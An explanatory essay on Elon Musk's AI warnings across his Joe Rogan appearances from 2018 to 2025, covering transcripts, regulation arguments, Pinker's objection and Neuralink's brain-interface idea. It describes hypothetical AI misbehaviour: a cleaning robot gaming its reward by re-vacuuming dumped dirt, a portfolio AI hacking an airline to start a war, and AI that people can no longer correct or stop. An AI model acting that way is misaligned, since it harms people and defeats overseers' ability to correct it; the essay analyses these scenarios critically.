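# Elon Musk's AI Warnings on The Joe Rogan Experience, 2018 to 2025

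## The seven conversations and what Musk was building at each

Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, appeared on the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience* seven times between September 2018 and October 2025. Artificial intelligence came up each time. In the first conversation, he said he had spent years trying and failing to persuade people to slow it down. From the fourth onwards, he also ran an AI company, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

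Musk's other ventures include Neuralink, which makes implants that connect the brain to computers; the Boring Company, which digs tunnels; and the social network Twitter, which he bought and renamed X. At the time of the early conversations, AI took up a modest part of his working life. According to Rev's *Joe Rogan Elon Musk Podcast Transcript May 7, 2020* (2020), he put Neuralink at perhaps 5% of his "brain cycles", far behind Tesla and SpaceX.

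Joe Rogan is an American comedian whose podcast guests have ranged from entrepreneurs to Senator Bernie Sanders. He came to AI as a layman, and told Musk in 2018 that he had not considered the subject until he recorded a podcast with the writer Sam Harris, who frightened him about it. His questions tend to go further than what his guest has said, and he often supplies a phrase that Musk then accepts. In 2018, for example, Rogan said "out of control countdown", and Musk agreed to "out of control".

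The show has no script or fixed list of questions. The first six conversations with Musk each lasted between about two hours and twenty minutes and nearly three and a half hours, about seventeen hours in total, and AI was only one of many topics. Fortune's *Weed, Flamethrowers, and AI* (2018) described the first as running from flamethrowers to the end of the universe, while Musk sipped whiskey. The format let him explain himself at greater length than a news interview would allow. It also led to many offhand statements about AI, some of them half joking, so a figure he mentioned in passing deserves less weight than an argument he returned to over several years.

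The audience was large, though good figures are scarce. Podcastpedia's *JRE #1169*, an anonymous wiki page, credits the first conversation with about 69 million YouTube views and calls it the most-viewed podcast episode on the site. Android Authority also lists it among the show's most-viewed episodes but gives no number. Many viewers probably came for something other than AI, since Musk smoked marijuana on camera. BBC's *Elon Musk smokes marijuana live on web show* reported that Tesla's shares fell more than nine per cent afterwards, on a day when a key executive also left, and NASA's administrator publicly rebuked Musk.

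### Dates, companies and subjects

Sources give different dates for the first episode. Reuters' *Tesla's Musk smokes marijuana on comedy podcast* (2018) placed it late on Thursday (6 September 2018), and Reisinger (2018), in *NASA Chief*, gave the same day. The Singju Post, which publishes transcripts, has 7 September, probably because the show went out live from California, where it was still Thursday evening when Friday began further east. Tesla North (2021) reported the third episode's release on the day itself, 11 February 2021. Sources also give two dates for the last episode, but the show's own listing, The Joe Rogan Experience's *#2404* (2025), has 31 October 2025.

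| Episode | Date | Musk's AI interests at the time | AI subjects discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1169 | 6 September 2018 | Neuralink; Tesla's driver assistance; off OpenAI's board since earlier that year | AI beyond human control; his failed calls for regulation; merging with AI |
| #1470 | 7 May 2020 | Neuralink, with no human implant yet; Tesla | Brain implants and "AI symbiosis" |
| #1609 | 11 February 2021 | Neuralink; Tesla | A government regulator for AI |
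| #2054 | 31 October 2023 | xAI, launched that July; Neuralink; Tesla, now with a humanoid robot, Optimus | "Anti-human" AI; ChatGPT as "woke"; the letter calling for a pause |
| #2223 | 4 November 2024 | xAI and Grok; Neuralink, with a first human implant that year; Tesla | Meaning in life once machines do everything better; the odds of a good outcome |
| #2281 | 28 February 2025 | xAI and Grok; Neuralink; Tesla | Dates for superhuman AI; the chance of annihilation; truth-seeking AI |
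| #2404 | 31 October 2025 | xAI and Grok; Neuralink; Tesla | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman |

The share of each episode spent on AI varies widely. In 2018 and 2020, Musk explained his reasoning for minutes at a time. The November 2024 conversation took place on the eve of the American presidential election, and Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2223 (2024)*, a compilation of his stated beliefs, found only a short passage on AI among the campaign talk. The February 2025 conversation dealt mostly with government spending, which Musk was then trying to cut for the Trump administration.

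When Musk told Rogan in 2018 that nobody had listened to his warnings, he was already part of the AI industry and had funded some of the work he wanted others to slow. He had co-founded OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT, in 2015. Pastis (2023) reports in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon’* that he sat on its original board until 2018 and had also been an early investor in DeepMind, the British laboratory that Google bought. He also ran Neuralink and was in charge of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that uses the same family of techniques as other modern AI.

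Until 2023, Musk funded and criticized AI laboratories that other people ran, while his own companies used AI for cars and implants. In March of that year he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of more powerful models. In July he announced xAI, which had recruited staff from DeepMind and Microsoft and whose stated aim was to "understand the true nature of the universe". The October 2023 episode is therefore the first in which he spoke about the danger of AI as the head of a company competing with OpenAI and Google. The following week, after he had attended the British government's AI safety summit, GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) said that he "has long played it both ways on AI". That was also true in 2018, though he had much less of his own at stake then.

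Musk had been warning publicly about AI for about four years when he first appeared on Rogan's show. In a 2014 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology he said, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." He compared AI's developers to the man in horror stories who is sure he can control the demon with his pentagram and holy water. He helped found OpenAI the following year. In 2017, as Pastis recounts, he told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", unlike car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, which harm individuals but not society as a whole. That summer he wrote on Twitter that AI carried "vastly more risk than North Korea", and that competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.

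In these early statements, Musk warned of two separate dangers, a machine that its makers cannot control and a weapon that governments fight over. He raised both again in September 2018, when he told Rogan that AI was "definitely going to be outside of human control" and that the most likely danger on the way to serious AI was people using it against each other.

### Four terms

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is an AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Some writers compare it to an average adult and others to a leading professional in every field, and that choice alone can shift a forecast of AGI by many years. *Superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Musk usually talks about AI at this level. In 2023 he spoke of "digital super intelligence", and in February 2025 he distinguished an AI smarter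 than the smartest human from one smarter than all humans combined.

Rogan tends to ask when machines will become "sentient", meaning able to feel or have experiences. Sentience is different from intelligence. An AI could in principle outperform every living scientist without feeling anything, and the dangers Musk describes do not depend on whether it is sentient.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second kind includes outcomes that people survive, such as rule by a machine government that they could never remove. Musk has worried about both. In Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2281 (2025)*, he gives odds for "annihilation", which is extinction, but also describes an all-powerful and oppressive AI as "a miserable outcome", which people would presumably survive.

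An *objective function* is the measure that a system is built to maximise. Problems arise when that measure doesn't match what its maker wants. Suppose a household cleaning robot scores a point for every gram of dirt it picks up. It could score well by cleaning the floor, but it could score higher by repeatedly emptying its dust bag onto the carpet and vacuuming up the same dirt. It would do this without any malfunction or ill will, because its owner wanted a clean floor but rewarded it for collecting dirt. Musk sometimes calls this measure a "utility function", as he did in October 2023, when he imagined an AI whose makers regarded humanity as a plague.

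### Recordings and transcripts

The sources are the recordings, which settle any dispute about wording, and transcripts and press reports by people unconnected to the show. *The Joe Rogan Experience* broadcast the first episode live. Tesla North noted that the 2021 episode was at first available only on Spotify and reached YouTube shortly afterwards, and transcript.lol's *PowerfulJRE Transcript on Youtube* lists the October 2023 episode among the videos on Rogan's channel. Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #1169 (2018)* claims, without giving evidence, that the original video of the first episode is no longer on YouTube.

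The two full transcripts of the 2018 conversation differ in places that matter. In The Singju Post's version, Musk says that AI "isn't formed strangely by the human limbic system", the part of the brain he associates with primal drives. Sonix's automated transcript, *Joe Rogan Experience #1169*, has "is informed strangely", which means the opposite. The Sonix wording is right, because in the next sentence Musk calls AI in large part "our id writ large", meaning human appetite and fear on a bigger scale, and that only follows if the limbic system does shape AI.

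The two transcripts also divide up the most quoted exchange differently. In The Singju Post's version, Rogan says "Nobody listened" first and Musk repeats it. In Sonix's, the words finish Musk's own sentence about having tried for years. Sonix doesn't name the speakers, so readers must infer them from context, but its order is more natural, because in The Singju Post's version Rogan says that nobody listened before Musk has told him so. Musk says the words at least once in both.

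Rev's transcript of the 2020 episode is easier to use because it gives a speaker and a time for every turn. Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #1470 (2020)* treats it as the text of record. The transcript still contains errors, such as "lymphic system" for limbic system and "brain in a vent" for the philosophers' brain in a vat. Press quotations are less accurate. In Rev's transcript, Musk says that even with benign AI "we're kind of left behind", but Futurism quoted him as saying "we are being left behind". Futurism's version keeps the meaning, but its wording is not reliable enough to build an argument on.

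Accounts of the 2021 and 2023 episodes rely more heavily on reporters. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Elon Musk Talks Auto Safety and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a long exchange about regulators and seat belts, which is a small part of a three-and-a-half-hour conversation. Two reports cover the October 2023 episode: Oman Observer's *Musk warns of AI posing existential risk if it were 'anti-human'* (2023), from the news agency dpa, and Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* (2023), which first appeared in TheStreet. Their main quotations match except for a few words, which suggests that two reporters listened to the episode independently.

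Machine transcripts of the later episodes need the most care. Speak's *#2404* labels the speakers 0 and 1, and gives the show's recorded opening announcement the same label as Musk. It also often renders the word "I" as "Ai", so a search for remarks about AI returns dozens of unrelated ones. For November 2024, *Elon Musk Explains How Neuralink Will Save Humans From The AI Apocalypse!* (2024) names the speakers, but its transcript is based on another channel's 165-minute copy of the episode. Musk Wiki gives the episode's length as about three hours and eight minutes. If both figures are right, about 23 minutes are missing, so a line absent from the transcript may still have been spoken in the episode.

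Secondary pages are weaker still. Musk Wiki's quotations match The Singju Post's text, but it counts the November 2024 episode as Musk's third appearance when it was his fifth. JRE Archived Research Series' *Elon Musk* advertises the same episode as "the most anticipated interview of 2026". The worst case is Founderboat's *Tesla / SpaceX / xAI* (2025), which quotes Musk as saying in the last episode, from October 2025, that there is "about a 20% chance that AI leads to human extinction", and states that he opened the conversation with this assessment. Speak's transcript instead begins with Jeff Bezos's muscles and moves on to strongmen, Sam Altman, an interstellar comet and a rocket launch. Musk did mention a 20 percent chance of annihilation to Rogan, but in February 2025, and the October quotation should not count as his unless someone can find it in the recording.

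## Why Musk said in 2018 that AI would escape human control

In the first third of their 2018 conversation, Rogan asked Musk whether AI was one of his main worries about the future. Musk said it was, but that it worried him less than before, "mostly due to taking more of a fatalistic attitude". He answered "Pretty much" when Rogan suggested that he worried less because he had given up some hope.

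Musk said AI was "not necessarily bad", but he expected that people would not control it. Before that point, he expected them to use it against one another. He first said that using AI as a weapon would be "very tempting", then went further and said, "In fact, it will be used as a weapon."

Rogan asked how long it would be before a machine could decide for itself what was right and wrong, improve itself and protect itself from people. Musk gave no date, but replied that a company is already a "cybernetic collective" of people and machines, and that Google Search and its users are another. This changed the subject from a machine with its own purposes to systems whose purposes come from the people in them.

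Musk also called humans "the biological bootloader for AI". A bootloader is the small program that loads the operating system when a computer starts, and then has nothing more to do. Musk thought people would keep building more capable AI until humans accounted for very little of the world's intelligence. He expected AI to inherit human drives, because the things people like, hate and fear are all on the internet.

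Rogan then asked whether the world was in a "doomsday countdown". Musk would not go that far and preferred the word "singularity", a point beyond which nobody can predict events. He compared it to the edge of a black hole. "It could be terrible, and it could be great," he said, and added, "one thing is for sure, we will not control it".

The Singju Post introduces its transcript by saying that Musk feared unregulated AI could become more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sonix's transcript, which runs to the end of the conversation, does not include that comparison. Musk's position on the show was milder and vaguer than The Singju Post's summary of it.

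### Misuse, loss of control and replacement

Musk talked about three different dangers as if they were one. The first is misuse, where people control an AI and use it against other people. The second is loss of control, where nobody can direct, correct or stop the AI any longer. The third is replacement, where AI becomes the dominant intelligence on Earth and human wishes matter little.

Any of these could happen without the others. An army may control its AI-guided missiles very well, which is why they are useful as weapons. A computer worm can keep spreading when its author can no longer stop it, though it is far less intelligent than he is. People could also leave most of their thinking to machines and still be able to switch them off. The remedies differ too. A treaty on autonomous weapons would do little about a trading program that nobody can shut down.

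Musk supported his three predictions unevenly. His prediction of misuse depends only on the assumption that governments and criminals will treat AI as they have treated earlier technologies. His prediction of replacement rests on a trend, the growing share of intelligence that is not human. He offered Rogan hardly any argument for loss of control, beyond suggesting that a species with a small share of the intelligence cannot expect to be in charge. That conclusion holds only if some of the machines pursue ends that people did not choose or cannot change. Engines supply far more physical power than human muscles do, and people still control them because engines have no aims.

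He had explained that step a year earlier, when he spoke to American state governors. NBC News' *Elon Musk's first foray into high-level politics looked very different* (2025) recounts that Governor John Hickenlooper of Colorado pressed him on how AI could threaten civilization. Musk asked his audience to imagine an AI trying to raise the value of a portfolio of shares. It could buy shares in arms manufacturers, bet against companies that sell to consumers, and then start a war. To do so, it might hack an airline's computers, route a passenger plane over a war zone and send an anonymous tip that an enemy aircraft was overhead. Musk stressed that this was hypothetical. The NBC article circulates in an adapted copy, so its wording may not be exact, but SBS News' *Elon Musk talks cars, and humanity's fate* (2017) also reports that he warned the governors that an intelligence in the network could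 start wars by manipulating information.

The portfolio example is a better argument than anything Musk gave Rogan. The AI's owners want profit and give it an objective function that a war would satisfy, though nobody aims it at an enemy and it has no wish to harm anyone. The example assumes a very capable program, one that understands air-traffic systems, military behaviour and share prices well enough to combine them. It also assumes that nobody notices in time.

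It also holds up against an objection that Yann LeCun, then the head of AI at Facebook, made to Musk's warnings that summer. KPBS's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017) quotes LeCun as saying that people project their own nature onto machines when they imagine robots taking over. He said the desire to dominate goes with testosterone, which AI systems won't have, and not with intelligence. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a clever machine to want power as an ambitious man might. But the portfolio AI doesn't need a desire to dominate, because war is only a means of raising the number it is built to raise.

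Musk's remark to Rogan that AI is "our id writ large" suggests another possible reply, that a machine could pick up human drives from human material. He gave no evidence for this. A system trained on everything people have written about jealousy may describe it very well without ever acting out of jealousy.

Later in the AI discussion, Rogan imagined a machine that looks at human wars and pollution and decides that people aren't worth keeping. Musk was more interested in the possibility that AI would be indifferent to people. "How much do we think about chimps? Not much," he said. The comparison fits AI replacing people better than it fits a robot uprising, since people have cleared chimpanzees' forests without wishing the animals harm. Musk didn't develop the comparison.

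### The case for regulating early

Musk's practical proposal was regulation. Put into steps, his argument runs as follows:

1. Governments normally regulate a new technology only years after it has done serious harm.
2. After AI first does serious harm, there may be no years left in which to act.
3. Governments should therefore act before the harm, first by setting up a committee to find out what developers are doing and then by making rules.

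Musk described to Rogan how technologies usually come to be regulated. A technology causes damage or death, and there is an outcry and then an investigation. Years pass before a committee meets, officials write rules and somebody begins to enforce them. His example was the seat belt, which he thought the car industry had fought for "more than a decade", although the figures on deaths and injuries were "extremely obvious".

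Musk's account of the history is mostly accurate. Ford sold seat belts as an optional extra in the mid-1950s. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, and federal rules required belts in new cars from 1968, about twelve years after Ford first offered them. Musk exaggerated when he said that the industry had successfully fought off any regulation in that time. Wisconsin and some other states passed seat-belt laws in the early 1960s, and by the middle of the decade manufacturers were fitting front belts as standard. The industry's fiercest fight came later, over airbags. The Supreme Court wrote in 1983 that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against them. Drivers were also an obstacle, since most Americans left their belts unfastened until states began requiring their use, starting with New York in 1984.

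The first step is too sweeping as a general rule, though, because some regulators act in advance. Musk himself had given the governors an example. In e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, a transcript of his remarks on AI, he asked whether the average person would want to abolish the Federal Aviation Administration and trust aircraft makers not to cut corners. That agency inspects and certifies a new type of airliner before it carries passengers. As Musk says, such regulators are often created after disasters, but once they exist they don't have to wait for the next one. Creating a regulator for an industry that has never had one is the slow part.

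Safety rules sometimes come quickly. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety limits for experiments that combine the DNA of different organisms. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines a year later, before the technique had hurt anyone. But the biologists were a fairly small group who depended largely on public money, while the leading AI developers of 2018 included some of the richest companies in the world, so Musk's pessimism was more reasonable for AI than for new technologies in general.

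The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Musk spent the least time on. "You can't take 10 years," he told Rogan, counting from the point at which AI becomes dangerous. Rogan gave the reason, that an AI able to improve itself might produce thousands of years of innovation very quickly, and Musk simply agreed.

Whether there would be time to regulate AI after it caused harm depends on which danger Musk meant. If people could no longer correct an AI, they would not get a second attempt. Misuse could leave more time. In an NPR interview that KPBS republished, Hickenlooper worried that someone with powerful AI could shut down parts of a city by cutting off its electricity or water. A government could still investigate and pass laws after such an attack. If misuse comes first, as Musk predicted, the public would probably see serious harm from AI while people still controlled it. His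 argument for regulation leaves out this warning period. Public outcry, an inquiry and new rules could follow, but they might come too late, or the rules might cover weapons and not an AI acting without human direction.

Another passage of the same conversation shows how reactive safety works when there is time for it. Rogan brought up a video of a Tesla driver asleep at the wheel while the car drove itself through traffic. Musk said Tesla had since changed the software so that if the driver doesn't touch the wheel, the car slows down, turns on its emergency lights and honks to wake him. Rogan suggested that Tesla hadn't thought of this when it first released the feature, and Musk answered that people fall asleep in cars all the time. Tesla could correct the problem after release because one sleeping driver endangers only the people near him and engineers can still change the software. Musk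 feared an AI system that would endanger far more people and that engineers could no longer change.

Musk proposed a modest remedy, an "insight committee" that would learn what was going on before anyone made rules. In his account of how rules are normally made, a similar body begins work only after the harm, and he wanted it to start before. This was the sensible part of his case, because learning what developers are doing costs little and would be worthwhile even if he had overestimated the danger.

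He was less open-minded about what the committee would find. "Once there is awareness people will be extremely afraid, as they should be," he told the governors, according to Higgins's Wall Street Journal report, *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*. He made no allowance for the possibility that a committee seeking insight might conclude that the danger was remote. His proposal also conflicts with his claim that AI is "definitely" going to be outside human control, because if that is true, no committee can help. The proposal makes sense only if people still have time to decide how AI develops, so he should have called the loss of control likely unless governments act.

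Musk also left out the best reason for involving governments, which is that a regulator could make every company pause at once and check that its work was safe, so that none lost ground by being careful. He had told the governors that companies "have to be racing" to build AI, because a competitor who has it will crush one who doesn't. If a chief executive were cautious, shareholders would soon ask why he was falling behind.

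Rogan said on the podcast that he didn't want the government to handle AI and would rather Musk did it. "I don't have the power to regulate other companies," Musk replied. Rogan then wondered whether companies could agree among themselves, as with agreements not to dump toxic waste in the ocean. Musk didn't challenge the suggestion, although a voluntary agreement is fragile in a race because whoever breaks it first gains the most.

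The race argument also makes Musk's proposal look incomplete. An American regulator can restrain every American company, but it has no authority over a laboratory in China, and governments seldom let a civilian agency restrain their own armed forces. Higgins reports that Musk doubted regulation would drive AI companies out of the United States. That doesn't address companies already abroad, even though Musk had warned in 2017 that competition between nations over AI could cause a world war.

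### Whether anybody listened

Musk explained his fatalism by saying that he had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, and "nobody listened". The transcripts differ on whether he or Rogan said those words first, but Musk certainly adopted them. Some minutes later he gave a kinder account, saying that he had warned Barack Obama, who "certainly listened", and had met with Congress and "all 50 governors". He now complained that "no one seemed to realize where this was going".

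Musk didn't tell Rogan when he met Obama or what he asked Obama to do. He said even less about Congress and named nobody he had met there. In October 2016, Obama's White House published a report on preparing for the future of AI. It urged companies to keep the government informed about their progress, which is close to the insight Musk wanted. But the report also concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence, the kind of danger Musk was describing, should have little effect on current policy. It is unclear whether Musk's meeting with Obama influenced the report.

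The meeting with the governors, in Providence, Rhode Island, on 15 July 2017, is much better documented. The National Governors Association's *NGA Summer Meeting Highlights Innovation, International Collaboration* (2017) says that Musk answered questions at the closing session. Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk said that robots would do everything better than people, himself included, and that he wasn't sure what to do about it. Morris's *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (2017) reports that he called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". He said that people wouldn't know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street.

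He also made nearly all of the argument for regulation that he would repeat to Rogan fourteen months later, but without the example of seat belts. The governors' replies varied. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, said he had spent much of his time in office trying to reduce regulation and was surprised by a proposal to regulate "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". Musk answered that most companies working on AI would "squawk" and complain that rules would stop innovation.

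That reply addressed the companies' likely objection but didn't answer Ducey, who had asked how anyone could write good rules for a technology that nobody yet understood. Musk gave a better answer when Ducey and Hickenlooper pressed him for specifics. He said the government should first understand what developers were doing, which largely conceded Ducey's point. Musk and Ducey differed mainly over how urgently the government needed to learn.

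Hickenlooper, a Democrat, said afterwards that you "could have heard a pin drop" while Musk spoke, and that he had thought about AI more than anything else from the weekend. He told his interviewer that government usually steps in after something gets "a little out of hand", and that by then any rule takes something away from people who already have it. This adds to Musk's case by explaining why late regulation is difficult as well as slow. Hickenlooper was looking into what states could do, and suggested that governors from both parties work on solutions together.

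Other governors were less struck. More than seven years later, NBC News contacted nearly 20 of those who had attended, and only Terry McAuliffe of Virginia gave a detailed account. He remembered that Musk had been very dark about AI and had scared many of the governors in the room. Dennis Daugaard of South Dakota remembered only that Musk was worried about AI. Others recalled the session as unremarkable. Memories after so long are weak evidence of how people felt at the time, but they suggest that few of the governors made AI a priority afterward.

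Politicians did listen to Musk, and at least one was persuaded enough to start looking for a response, but Musk didn't get regulation, or even the committee. This was partly because of what he asked for. A governor who left Providence convinced had no bill to draft, and setting up a body to monitor the country's leading AI laboratories would be a job for the federal government. Musk half admitted this to Rogan when he said that the people he warned either didn't quite understand, didn't think the danger was near, or were "not sure what to do about it". Fourteen months was also a short wait, since he had just told Rogan that regulation normally takes years.

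Others heard the warning and disagreed with it. Fortune (2017) noted that Musk's speech to the governors drew criticism from Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook. KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* mentioned that Google's co-founder Larry Page saw AI as a possible force for good, and cited a Vanity Fair article in which critics said that Musk was more interested in his brand than in saving the world. Their doubts about his motives don't bear on whether he was right. But when Musk complained on the podcast, he treated everyone who failed to act as someone who had failed to grasp the point, without distinguishing technology executives who disagreed from politicians who weren't listening.

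### Steven Pinker's objection

On a Wired podcast six months before the Rogan conversation, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker questioned whether Musk believed his own warnings. *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat* (Morris, 2018) quotes him as saying that if Musk were serious about the threat, "he'd stop building those self-driving cars", which Pinker called the first kind of advanced AI that people would see. Pinker added that Musk evidently wasn't worried that his cars would decide to mow people down on pavements and in parks.

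Musk replied on Twitter on 27 February 2018 that humanity was "in deep trouble" if even Pinker didn't understand the difference between "functional/narrow AI", such as a car's, and general AI. He wrote that general AI would have a million times more computing power and "an open-ended utility function".

The distinction is real, and it answers the point about runaway cars. A driving system has one task, and however well it performs, it cannot form a plan that involves the stock market or an airline's computers. Morris sided with Musk and called Pinker's remark "deeply silly", since we can learn very little about a general intelligence from a car designed not to kill people. Musk's figure of a million is a guess, because he had no general AI to compare with a car.

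Pinker's charge of inconsistency is stronger than Morris allowed. Morris granted that work on Autopilot might contribute something to general AI. Musk's account of the danger also began with people using AI as a weapon, which a narrow system is enough for. Software that recognizes a pedestrian in order to avoid him could help someone else's machine find him. This doesn't show that Tesla should have stopped. Musk told Rogan that he had hurried Autopilot out after a driver in an early Tesla fell asleep and killed a cyclist. Preventing such deaths may be worth a small contribution to a distant risk, and that argument would have been a stronger reply to Pinker than the one Musk tweeted.

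OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found, would also have been a stronger example for Pinker to use. It was trying to build general AI, so the distinction between narrow and general systems would not have excused it. Neither Musk nor Rogan mentioned OpenAI in the 2018 conversation, even when Musk described what he had done about the danger.

### Fatalism and optimism

Musk attributed his fatalism to failed lobbying, but that failure shows only that the people he had spoken to by 2018 had not regulated AI. They might do so later, and when Rogan asked whether people were now more inclined to listen, Musk himself said, "Maybe they will." Failed lobbying also does not show that AI is beyond control, because whether engineers can build a system that accepts correction is a technical question that does not depend on governors' interest in regulation. Musk could reasonably have concluded that regulation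 would probably come too late, but he had given no argument for his further claim that loss of control was certain.

He didn't behave like a fatalist either. He told Rogan that Neuralink was working on a brain interface to let people keep up with AI, a project that would be pointless if nothing could affect the outcome. Later he said people should take "the set of actions that are most likely to make the future better". He had described his fatalism to Rogan as an attitude from the start, and it seems to have been a way of worrying less about a campaign that had failed.

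After the conversation had moved on to social media and virtual reality, Musk told Rogan that he didn't want to sound too dark. "I'd rather be optimistic and wrong than pessimistic and right," he said, because pessimists are miserable. The remark is harmless as advice about mood, and Musk wasn't offering it as policy. It would be reckless if applied that way, because someone who is wrongly optimistic about a lethal technology takes no precautions against it. It therefore fits poorly with his demand that governments act before they have proof of harm.

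He reasoned differently about the climate in the same conversation. He called burning fossil fuels "the dumbest experiment in human history" because, he said, the damage becomes severe at some unknown concentration of carbon. His account of AI also involves an unknown threshold with a great deal to lose beyond it. He concluded that the world should speed up the move to electric cars and solar power, which his own company sold, whereas he had concluded that he should worry less about AI. When Rogan asked him much later what kept him awake at night, he said that running companies was hard, especially car companies, and didn't mention AI.

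## Merging with AI through a brain implant

Musk was fatalistic about AI in 2018, but he saw one good outcome. Rogan asked him whether people would merge with AI or AI would replace them, and Musk answered that the merge scenario was "probably the best". "If you can't beat it, join it," he said. He described merging people with AI as Neuralink's long-term purpose.

Musk imagined a merged mind as AI added to two existing parts of the brain. The limbic system produces primal drives, and the cortex does the thinking. He said that the cortex spends most of its computing power trying to keep the limbic system happy, and that he had never met anyone who wanted to delete either. AI would be a "tertiary cognition layer" that works with the cortex as closely as the cortex works with the limbic system.

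He thought people already had a crude version of this layer in their pockets. A phone stores every video perfectly and can look up almost anything, so he considered its owner "already a cyborg". But information passes between phone and owner through "a tiny straw". Output is the slowest part, and it got slower when people went from typing with ten fingers to two thumbs. In The Singju Post's transcript he concludes, "Solve the data rate problem." The Sonix transcript has "It's all the data rate problem", which doesn't make sense with the rest of the sentence. With a fast enough link, he said, the AI would not "de facto separate" from its user, and if billions of people had one, the future would be "the sum of human will".

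For this to protect anyone from AI, four things have to be true:

1. People cannot keep control of advanced AI from the outside.
2. Slow communication is what stops people from keeping up with it.
3. A fast link would keep an AI acting on its user's wishes.
4. The wishes of billions of users would add up to a future that people want.

Musk had given Rogan little support for the first beyond his own failed lobbying. The other three are specific to the implant.

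### Ten bits per second

In May 2020, according to Rev, Musk estimated a person's output to a computer at "optimistically, a hundred bits per second". A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Computers exchange billions of bits a second, and Musk said communicating with a person would eventually be "like talking to a tree" for a machine that fast.

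A hundred is roughly what you get by counting text the way a computer stores it. A very fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. Computers usually store each character as eight bits, which makes 80 bits a second. But English is predictable, and a reader who sees "th" can often guess the "e". Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that a character of English carries only about one bit once the reader takes the preceding text into account. Typing and speech then come out like this:

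| Activity | Words per minute | Characters per second | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing with thumbs | 40 | 3.3 | about 3 |
| Fast typing on a keyboard | 120 | 10 | about 10 |
| Conversation | 150 | 12.5 | about 13 |

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, compared information rates in typing, speech, video games, memory contests and laboratory tests of reaction. Most were near ten bits a second and the highest were a few tens, although the senses take in about a billion bits a second.

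One of their examples counts especially against Musk's argument. In blindfolded Rubik's Cube contests, competitors study the cube before covering their eyes. A cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, so it takes about 65 bits to specify one. A top competitor memorizes it in roughly five and a half seconds, or about 12 bits a second. Competitors make no moves during that time, so slow fingers can't be the limit.

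Zheng and Meister apply their result to Musk by name, predicting that his brain would still communicate with a computer at about ten bits a second through an implant. They say he might as well use a telephone.

Suppose a woman wants to give an AI a hundred words of instructions, or about 500 bits. This takes her two and a half minutes with her thumbs, 50 seconds on a keyboard if she types very fast, and 40 seconds aloud. A link carrying a billion bits a second would deliver the message in half a millionth of a second. But if she works out what she wants at ten bits a second, she still needs 50 seconds, which is three times faster than her thumbs but no faster than the keyboard. Musk's figures, a hundred bits a second against a billion, imply a ten-million-fold gain.

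In a 2025 reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argued that the brain works faster than the estimated ten bits a second, because that figure leaves out the mostly unconscious work of controlling the body. Their objection is fair for the brain as a whole, and it matters to someone who wants to move a robotic arm smoothly. It helps Musk's case for merging with AI much less, because his user would still be limited by how slowly she decides what she wants from the AI.

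Musk had given a better reply in 2020, before their paper existed. He told Rogan that speakers lose much of a complex idea when they compress it into words, so listeners get a "very incomplete understanding" at best. A face, for example, is hard to describe to a stranger. An implant that could send the remembered face itself would easily beat speech, and Zheng and Meister's figure doesn't rule that out, since it measures what people do and not everything they remember. But nobody has shown that one person's memory of a face would make sense in another person's brain.

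A person can also send more information without controlling more. Musk pointed out in 2018 that a photograph conveys far more than thumbs can type. Someone who photographs a friend can send a three-megabyte picture, which holds 24 million bits, with one tap. But she chose only where to point the camera and when to press the button. Many of the bits record leaves she may never have noticed on the tree behind her friend.

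### Who would be in charge

People can often control something with very few bits. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one item from a million. A patient can agree to an operation with one word, and the surgeon, who knows far more than she does, then makes hundreds of decisions on her behalf. Whether she stays in charge depends on the surgeon telling her the truth and stopping if she refuses, not on how quickly she can say no.

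Musk's best argument here is that the cortex already serves a simpler system, the limbic system. He conceded in 2020 that "the brain purist" would dispute his division of the brain. Most neuroscientists would, because emotion and reasoning both draw on circuits in the cortex and beneath it. But even if he is right, an AI running on a company's servers lacks the ties to its user that the cortex has to the limbic system. Those two evolved together, share one body and die if it dies, and hunger and pain have shaped the cortex's goals since birth. A faster connection between the AI and its user wouldn't create such ties.

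So a brain implant doesn't solve the original problem. Engineers still have to build an AI that does what its user wants and accepts correction. A person could direct such an AI by voice, and a faster connection wouldn't fix an AI that doesn't do what she wants.

She would also struggle to check the machine's work. Zheng and Meister estimate that people read at no more than about 45 bits a second. At 40 bits a second, she would need more than 2,800 years to read what a machine could send her in one hour at a billion bits a second. Most of that output might be trivial, but she would have to trust the machine to identify the parts that mattered.

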